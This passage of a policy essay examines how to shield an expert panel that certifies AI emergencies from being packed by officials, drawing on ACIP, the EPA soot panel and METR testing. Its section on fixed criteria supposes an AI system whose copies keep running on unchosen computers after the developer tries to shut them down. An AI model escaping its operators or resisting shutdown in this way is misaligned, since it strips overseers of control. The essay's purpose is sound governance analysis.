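A waiting period stops new members from voting for a fixed time, such as 90 days. An official therefore gains less by suddenly replacing members in the middle of a case. A 90-day wait would have prevented the new ACIP's vote on thimerosal, though probably not its later votes.

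California applies a related rule before people join its redistricting commission, excluding anyone who in the past 10 years has run for state or federal office, worked as a lobbyist or given a candidate $2,000 or more in a year. A similar rule for an AI panel could exclude people who had recently worked for a developer or for the official's campaign, but the panel would then lack the most recent inside knowledge.

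On the invented panel, a waiting period means that only 12 of the 15 members can vote after each annual round. If a certification still needs eight votes, five captured members among the 12 can block it, whereas blocking normally takes eight. The rule should therefore lower the requirement while members are waiting. If seven of the 12 votes are required, forcing a certification takes seven captured members and blocking one takes six.

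If an official dismisses the whole panel, nobody can vote until the 90 days are over, which helps an official who wants to prevent a declaration. The old members could keep voting until their successors qualify, but this would amount to protection from dismissal and might fail in court for the same reasons. A narrower rule would let new members vote immediately on new cases, but not on cases already open when they arrived. An official could then change the panel's future direction without choosing who decides pending cases.

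### Dismissal for cause

For-cause protection keeps officials from getting around staggered terms by firing members early. An official who wanted to fill eight seats at once would have to show cause for removing each of the eight members. After *Slaughter*, US law probably rules out this protection for a panel whose findings bind the President, but states and other countries can still use it.

California's redistricting commissioners have strong protection against removal. *California Government Code section 8252.5* allows the governor to remove a commissioner only for substantial neglect of duty, gross misconduct or inability to do the job. The commissioner must get written notice and a chance to respond, and two-thirds of the state Senate must agree. *California Elections Code section 21526* instead has a redistricting commission remove its own members, with seven votes and written reasons.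 This keeps politicians out of the decision, but it would be risky on the invented panel if a bare majority were enough, because eight captured members could expel the other seven.

For-cause protection also covers members who are merely bad at the job. Someone who has stopped following the field, or who misjudged the last two incidents, has committed no misconduct and could stay for up to five years. Adding "poor judgment" to the grounds for dismissal would allow such members to be removed, but an official could also use it to dismiss anyone whose vote the official disliked.

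### Should elected officials be able to replace the experts?

All these rules hold back officials with good reasons for replacing members as well as those with bad ones. Voters elect and can remove a president or a legislature, but they never chose the panel. If its members are wrong, take money from the companies they judge, or learned their trade on systems no longer in use, somebody who answers to the public should be able to replace them. A researcher appointed in late 2021 would have joined the panel before ChatGPT existed and could still be voting in late 2026. Such a panel's mistakes could shut down a system that hospitals depend on or leave a dangerous one running.

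The rules can also protect a panel that an administration has already packed. If an administration fills 12 of the 15 seats during a four-year term, the first three seats to open under its successor are the ones it never filled. All 12 of its appointees therefore remain after the successor's first round of appointments, and nine remain after the second. The successor gets a majority in the third round. EPA Administrator Michael Regan faced a similar problem in 2021.

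The White House took three days to give a reason for dismissing the National Science Board, according to Times Higher Education's *National Science Foundation's future in doubt after board cull* (2026). The reason seems to have concerned how its members were appointed. The Standing's *Trump fires all 22 members of the National Science Board* (2026) quotes NPR on "constitutional questions" about whether people the Senate never confirmed could exercise the board's powers. This concern is serious for a body that approves spending, and it would be more serious for one that could trigger emergency powers. It would justify asking the Senate to confirm the members, but it does not explain why all 22 had to leave on the same day.

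The objection is right that elected officials should eventually be able to change the panel, and staggered terms let them. An official who wins an election can appoint a majority by the third round of appointments. If that is too slow for a field that changes as fast as AI, legislators can choose three-year terms and accept that one official could take over the panel a year earlier. For-cause removal rules can already cover members with conflicts of interest. Dismissing all the members at once requires a fault they all share, such as an unlawful selection process, and a court or auditor could check whether it exists.

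The objection is harder to answer when the panel seems to be wrong during an emergency, because nobody can wait for the next vacancy. It helps to separate the power to replace the panel from the power to overrule it. Elected officials could keep the power to overrule, provided that they used it openly and gave reasons. Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, suggested something similar for the UN. Experts without current ties to industry or government would write the panel's main report, and a council of 40 countries would review it. Any country could record its disagreement in a footnote, but changing the experts' text would take a two-thirds vote, or 27 countries. Readers could then see what the experts had concluded and which governments objected.

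California's voters openly overruled their redistricting commission in November 2025. Texas had redrawn its congressional districts to help Republicans, and California's legislature responded with a map that could win Democrats as many as five seats. About 65% of voters approved it in early returns, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Passes New House Maps in Triumph for Newsom* (2025). The measure replaced the commission's congressional map for three elections but kept the commission and required it to resume drawing those maps after the 2030 census. The example shows that elected politicians can get their way without taking over a panel, since nobody had to dismiss a commissioner or pretend that the new map was the commission's work. The motive was openly partisan, so the example is not evidence that overruling a panel leads to better decisions.

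If an official can overrule the panel, the panel cannot force a reluctant government to act. But an official who overrules the panel has to take responsibility for the decision, whereas one who restaffs it can claim that the experts agree. This difference matters only if someone outside the government can judge the official's reasons. In an AI emergency much of the evidence may be secret, so the law would have to require the official to give the full reasons to people cleared to read them, such as members of both parties on the congressional intelligence committees.

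## Published criteria, default rules and substitute panels

An official may replace a panel's members despite rules on appointments, terms and votes. Some protections would still work, because they don't depend on who holds the seats. A law can define an emergency in advance, or specify what happens when nobody can vote. If the official panel fails anyway, an outside group can take up its work.

### Criteria fixed in advance

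Suppose a law requires a panel to decide only whether an AI system "poses a grave danger". A captured majority can answer no, and outsiders will struggle to prove it wrong. Now suppose the law instead lists three conditions for a loss of control: copies of the system are running on computers its operators did not choose, the developer has tried to shut them down, and some are still running 24 hours later. The panel must vote on each condition separately and publish each member's vote, along with any written dissents. A majority that wants to deny the emergency must then say which condition is not met, and a single honest member can point out in a dissent, for example, that 400 copies were still running the day after the attempted shutdown.

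The majority can still vote as the official wants, but it has to make a specific claim that others may be able to check. Willing replacements should also be harder to find, since few respected experts want to sign a statement that a server log could later disprove. If the evidence is secret, the panel can still publish its vote on each condition without the logs.

Recorded votes show how divided a panel was. *Disbanded EPA clean air science panel* (Frey, 2019) reports that when the EPA's clean air committee, CASAC, discussed soot limits in October 2019, two of its six members supported tightening them and four thought they were good enough. The EPA later kept its limits, but that decision alone doesn't show that the committee was split.

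But if an official replaces every panel member, there may be nobody left to dissent. A staff assessment published before the vote can partly make up for this. The EPA's staff had published a draft that questioned the soot limits but also set out a possible argument for keeping them. In *The Experts Have Spoken*, Goldman (2019) pointed out that the Administrator could use this argument only by being selective about which new studies to accept. Goldman works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, which wanted tighter limits, but anyone could check her reading against the draft.

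Published criteria also need a penalty for ignoring them. ACIP had a public framework for weighing evidence, but Kennedy's COVID-19 order took effect despite the medical societies' complaint that he had bypassed it. A law could provide that a finding has no legal force unless the panel has voted on every condition.

### Tests that go out of date

A condition based on failed shutdowns might stay usable for years, but it can't be met until something has gone wrong. One based on a system's capabilities could be met earlier, but it depends on AI tests, which quickly become outdated.

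METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, publishes one of the best-known measures, the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that a model is predicted to complete half the time. METR runs the model six times on each of a set of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, then fits a curve to the results to find the task length at which the success rate falls to 50%.

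If a legislature had made a time horizon of 20 hours one condition for an emergency in August 2025, that condition would have become impossible to measure reliably within nine months. The threshold would have seemed remote at first, because GPT-5, which METR added that month, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On May 8, 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and posted a notice in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

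The main difficulty is a shortage of long tasks. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubled the number that take a person eight hours or longer, but it still had only 31 of these. METR also needs skilled people to do each new long task so that it can measure how long they take.

Somebody therefore has to keep updating the criteria, and an official who can't control the panel may try to control the update instead. Suppose the criteria require a horizon of 10 hours and a model scores 12. In March, METR (2026) discussed how its modelling choices affect such results. One correction for uncertain task lengths might cut the best models' horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out anything from no reduction to 60%. A 30% cut would bring this model down to 8.4 hours, and there would be no emergency. Capping task length at eight hours reduces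 horizons by only 10% to 15%, which would leave the model above 10 hours. An expert could defend either adjustment, so whoever chooses between them could decide whether there is an emergency without replacing a panel member or altering a test result.

The choice of tasks matters even more. When METR (2026) applied its method to tasks that involve using a computer by sight, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks. An updater who wanted fewer emergencies certified could add such tasks to the test and say, accurately, that it now covered more of what people do.

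An official who wants a denial could also block the update. If nobody writes longer tasks, the panel can say the evidence does not reliably show that the condition is met.

METR publishes its analysis code and data and keeps its older series of results available beside the newer one, so outsiders can see how much a change of method moved the scores. A law could require the same safeguards and apply new criteria only to cases that begin after the change. It could also have a body that the panel's appointing authority doesn't choose update the criteria. That body would need its own protection, because a small testing group that depends on a few funders and on developers' cooperation might be easier to pressure than a panel of 15.

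### What happens when nobody can vote

A default rule sets out what happens if a panel cannot act. Without a clear one, even the members may not know the panel's status. Three days after Judge Murphy suspended most of ACIP's members in March 2026, Robert Malone, one of those suspended, posted that the government would disband the committee and create a new one. Hours later he called this a miscommunication. Owermohle, Christensen and Tirrell (2026), in *Federal vaccine panel in disarray after judge blocks changes*, report that a health official had apparently also told the chairman that the committee no longer existed, and that the department's spokesman dismissed any unannounced plan as speculation. A certifying panel would need a default that takes effect on a date anyone can check, without an official announcement.

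Suppose an official dismisses all the members of a panel that had a 70% chance of certifying an emergency. The table compares four default rules for this case. The other body in the last row has an assumed 60% chance of certifying. The gains and losses are changes in the official's chance of getting the preferred result.

| Default after a mass dismissal | Chance of certification | Official who wants a denial | Official who wants a declaration | Whom it rewards |
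|---|---|---|---|---|
| No certification | 0% | Gains 70 points | Loses 70 points | The one who wants a denial |
| Automatic certification | 100% | Loses 30 points | Gains 30 points | The one who wants a declaration |
| Old members stay until lawfully replaced | 70% | No change | No change | Neither, at first |
| Another body decides | 60% | Gains 10 points | Loses 10 points | Whoever expects that body to be friendlier |

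If a law sets no default, the result is usually "no certification." That lets an official prevent a declaration without finding any replacements, and it puts no pressure on the official to fill the seats. ACIP's default was similar, since its old recommendations stayed in force but it could not issue new ones. The government took 44 days to appeal Murphy's order and another 44 to ask for a faster appeal, according to CIDRAP's *Welcome! Everything is fine…except there is still no ACIP quorum*. The article, which is critical of Kennedy, calls the government's urgency "manufactured" because newly vetted members could have met at any time.

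Automatic certification removes that incentive, but it gives officials who want emergency powers a reason to dismiss the panel, especially a skeptical one. If the panel had only a 20% chance of certifying, dismissing it would raise the chance to 100%. If the default covered every vacancy, a clerical mistake like the one that ended ACIP's charter could also trigger an emergency declaration.

A milder version would impose only temporary measures that give officials no new powers, such as requiring the developer to preserve its logs and pause the suspect system for a week. An official who wanted the panel to deny that there was an emergency would then lose by dismissing it, and one who wanted emergency powers would gain little. The pause could still do harm if hospitals or power companies relied on the system, so the law would have to let someone grant exceptions.

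If the old members stay in place until lawful successors arrive, neither kind of official benefits immediately from dismissing them. But somebody, probably a judge, has to decide whether the successors are lawful, which can take months. An official who likes the current members could also keep them indefinitely by never naming successors. For a binding panel in the US, the rule would probably face the same constitutional objection as for-cause protection. Even an official who obeyed the rule could cancel the members' passes and computer accounts.

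Sending the decision to another body works best when the official can't predict how that body will vote. Experts drawn by lot from a cleared pool would be less predictable than a standing committee. Naming the health secretary as the substitute, as the law on the Medicare savings board did, rewards an administration for leaving the board's seats empty.

Some states' vaccine laws use a fifth kind of default, which is to keep the last advice the state trusted. California tied insurance coverage to federal recommendations as they stood on January 1, 2025, and let its health department modify them. Oregon adopted the federal rules for preventive services in effect on June 30, 2025, and let its public health officer add vaccines. Freezing the advice works for a list of vaccines, at least until a new vaccine appears. It would be a poor default for emergencies, because it would normally preserve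 a finding that no emergency exists.

Whichever default a law adopts should apply when too few members can vote, for any reason. If it applies only when every seat is empty, an official can avoid it by leaving a few members in place. On a 15-member panel that needs eight votes, dismissing seven leaves eight people who must all agree.

### The soot panel that met without the EPA

On October 10, 2019, exactly a year after the EPA disbanded its specialist panel on soot, the former members met for two days. The Union of Concerned Scientists hosted the meeting, and the members volunteered their time. Frey, an air pollution researcher at North Carolina State University, chaired the group of 20.

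The panel copied much of the official procedure. The Union of Concerned Scientists published the members' biographies, the eligibility rules, the questions members had to answer, the comments they wrote before the two-day meeting, and videos of both days. The public could also submit comments. Most of the 20 members worked at universities or for state agencies, but one had retired from the electric power industry's research institute.

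The group agreed that the limits did not protect public health. It recommended an annual limit of 8 to 10 micrograms per cubic meter, down from 12, and a daily limit of 25 to 30, down from 35. It mostly praised the EPA staff's draft, but called the argument for keeping the existing limits "specious".

According to Frey, CASAC had asked the EPA in April to bring the specialists back, but Andrew Wheeler, then the Administrator, refused. He appointed a smaller group of consultants instead and did not allow them to deliberate with the committee. The outside panel also could not question the agency's scientists directly. Goldman explains that in a normal review its members would have done so, and the staff would have revised their assessment in response.

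Wheeler kept the limits anyway. Before he decided, the meeting's organizers had urged readers of Scientific American to comment on the EPA's draft rule, as any citizen could.

The panel may have had more influence later. Most members of the next CASAC favored the same annual range, and the limit that the EPA chose in 2024 fell within it. The two groups were not independent, because the new committee's chair, Elizabeth Sheppard, and another member, Judith Chow, had both sat on the 2019 panel. But a large group of specialists had reached this conclusion in 2019, before Michael Regan chose the new committee, which makes it harder to argue that he created the result by picking its members. The EPA chose the limit more than four years after the panel's report, and an AI emergency would be over long before that much time had passed.

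### Medical societies, states and insurers after June 2025

The American Academy of Pediatrics kept publishing its own childhood schedule, which in 2026 recommended more routine vaccines than the CDC's (Medical Economics, 2026). In September 2026, several medical societies issued vaccine advice for the coming respiratory virus season to fill the gap left by the CDC (Landi, 2026, *Leading medical groups release flu, COVID vaccine recommendations as CDC guidance lags*).

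The societies had expertise and readers, but they were less open than ACIP. Your Local Epidemiologist (2026), in *A win for your access to vaccines, federal accountability, and health*, supported the societies' lawsuit but noted that they had so far held all their deliberations in private. The Vaccine Integrity Project, which reviews vaccine research, publishes its search methods so that others can check its conclusions. A substitute can also be independent of the official without being neutral. Supporters of Kennedy can object that pediatricians earn money from giving vaccines and that their academy is suing him.

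The academy could not protect doctors from the lawsuits that Kennedy warned of in August 2025. A pediatrician who thought the academy's schedule was better might still hesitate to follow it, because the academy cannot put a vaccine on the official list. An AI company or cloud provider would face a similar choice if an unofficial panel told it to cut off a dangerous system. Even if the company believed the panel, customers could sue it for breach of contract, and the panel's finding would not be a legal defense.

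States could give the substitute panels some legal force. By January 20, 2026, 28 states, including Washington, D.C., had announced that they would stop following federal advice on some or all childhood vaccines, up from 22 the previous September, according to KFF's *State Recommendations for Routine Childhood Vaccines* (2026). The number departing from federal advice on all childhood vaccines rose from nine to 25 over the same period. By March 10 the total had reached 30, according to KFF's *The Court’s Opening Shot on Federal Vaccine Policy Changes* (2026).

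Fewer states changed their laws. The Association of Immunization Managers' *2025/2026 State Legislative Sessions* (2026) lists 14 enacted bills that responded to the federal changes between August 2025 and July 2026, in 11 states and Washington, D.C. The association represents government vaccination programs. It found 36 bills, enacted or not, that sought to loosen state laws' ties to ACIP:

| Approach to ACIP in state law | Bills |
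|---|---|
| Add other bodies with equal or greater weight | 21 |
| Remove ACIP entirely | 10 |
| Keep its advice as of an earlier date | 5 |

Most of the 36 concerned what the state recommends or what insurers must cover, 13 concerned which vaccines pharmacists and other providers may give, and only two dealt with liability. Vermont's new law protects providers from liability when they follow the state health commissioner's standing orders. That addresses part of Kennedy's warning, but a state can't add a vaccine to the federal compensation program.

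Of the 36 bills, 34 gave a role to the state health department or its commissioner, and 26 gave one to medical societies. Many states have therefore moved power from a committee that a federal official can restaff to an official whom a governor may be able to replace. Spreading the decision across many states makes it harder for one person to control, but it also divides the country, and KFF describes a red-blue divide in how states responded. States could respond because they already regulate pharmacists, schools and many insurers. A state would have more trouble enforcing an emergency finding against an AI system running in another state's data centers.

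AHIP, a trade association whose members cover more than 200 million Americans, voluntarily promised free coverage through 2026 of every vaccine that ACIP recommended as of September 1, 2025, according to KFF's *Recent Changes in Federal Vaccine Recommendations*. In May 2026 it extended its commitment on routine vaccines through 2027, according to a Guardian report relayed in Crooks and Liars' *Once Again, Insurance Companies To Cover Routine Vaccines* (2026). UnitedHealthcare went further and named three medical societies whose recommendations it would accept, according to PolitiFact's *How court ruling on vaccine policy affects insurance* (2026). If an insurer chooses to follow a society's advice, that advice can determine who pays for a vaccine.

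These promises did more to preserve existing coverage than to extend it to new products. Moderna's 2026 flu vaccine, for example, was too new for AHIP's list. The societies also could not fill ACIP's place in the Vaccines for Children program. Rochelle Walensky, a former CDC director, told a conference in autumn 2026 that no policies on the program's coverage were moving forward, according to IDSA Reporter's *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (2026). She also listed unresolved federal questions, including whether to recommend an extra early dose of measles vaccine during the current outbreak. At the same session, Jason Goldman, a past president of the American College of Physicians, called the societies' guidance "a Band-Aid, but a necessary one" and said the societies lack the resources to replace ACIP.

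### The effect on vaccination

Vaccination rates can't yet show whether the substitutes worked. In the 2025–26 school year, 92.4% of kindergartners had their required measles, mumps and rubella shots, slightly fewer than the year before, according to CBS News' *School vaccination rates inch down again to record low*. Before the pandemic the rate was 95%, the level that makes outbreaks unlikely. KFF's *Kindergarten Routine Vaccination Rates Continue to Decline* (2026) reported that more than three-quarters of states were below that level in 2025–26. The share of children with an exemption from a required vaccine rose from 3.6% to 4.2%.

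James Campbell, who chairs the pediatricians' infectious diseases committee, blamed "chaos and confusion" in the recommendation systems. That may explain some of the new exemptions, because many parents would have requested them after Kennedy replaced ACIP. But exemptions had also set records in each of the three previous years, and most of these children had received their infant vaccines long before 2025. The hepatitis B rate was unchanged, as expected, because babies born after the December 2025 vote won't start kindergarten until about 2030.

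Researchers could get an earlier answer by comparing infants in states that followed the academy with those in states that followed the CDC. They would need to allow for differences from before 2025, because many of the states that rejected the federal changes may already have had higher vaccination rates. A widening of the gap after the split would suggest that the substitutes had some effect.

### What an outside AI panel could see

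Frey's group could do its work because the studies were public and the EPA had published its draft assessment. The medical societies also started from published research. An outside AI panel would need access to the system, the developer's logs and reports of past incidents, and the developer holds most of these.

METR, an outside evaluator, has a policy of publishing a model's time horizon only once the model is public. It can test public models with the same access as other customers, and it also tests some unreleased models, for which it has to set up access controls. If a developer kept a dangerous model for its own use, people outside the company might never see the model's score.

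Even with access, testing usually takes at least one to two weeks. The roughly 1,000 runs should take about a day, but equipment and tasks break, and people must check whether the model's score is legitimate. METR also warns that it may skip some models because its capacity is limited, and its list of recent models without a time horizon has included Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5. An outside panel that relied on METR might find no measurement of the system it was worried about.

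METR keeps many of its tasks private, presumably so that developers can't train models on them, and will test open models only through providers that don't retain the data. Outsiders can therefore check METR's calculations but can't fully repeat its tests. That is a reasonable trade, but a substitute panel would have to trust METR's results.

These tests show what a model can do, but to find out whether a system had escaped its operators' control, a panel would need records of what the system did and of the attempts to stop it. Regulators can demand some of these records, as the EU's AI Office has done, and members of the EU's scientific panel can ask the office to request documents for them. A group outside government has no such right and depends on what the developer agrees to share.

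Dismissed members of an official AI panel would be in a worse position than Frey's colleagues were. They would lose their access when they lost their seats, and confidentiality rules might stop them from using what they had already learned. A law could prepare for this by requiring developers to deposit their logs with a body that the appointing authority does not control, and by clearing a substitute panel to read them as soon as the default rule takes effect. This would give more people access to trade secrets and dangerous information, so developers would have good reason to object.

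Without such a deposit, an outside panel could test the public version of a model and point out that the official panel had skipped a condition, but it could not tell whether any copies were still running.
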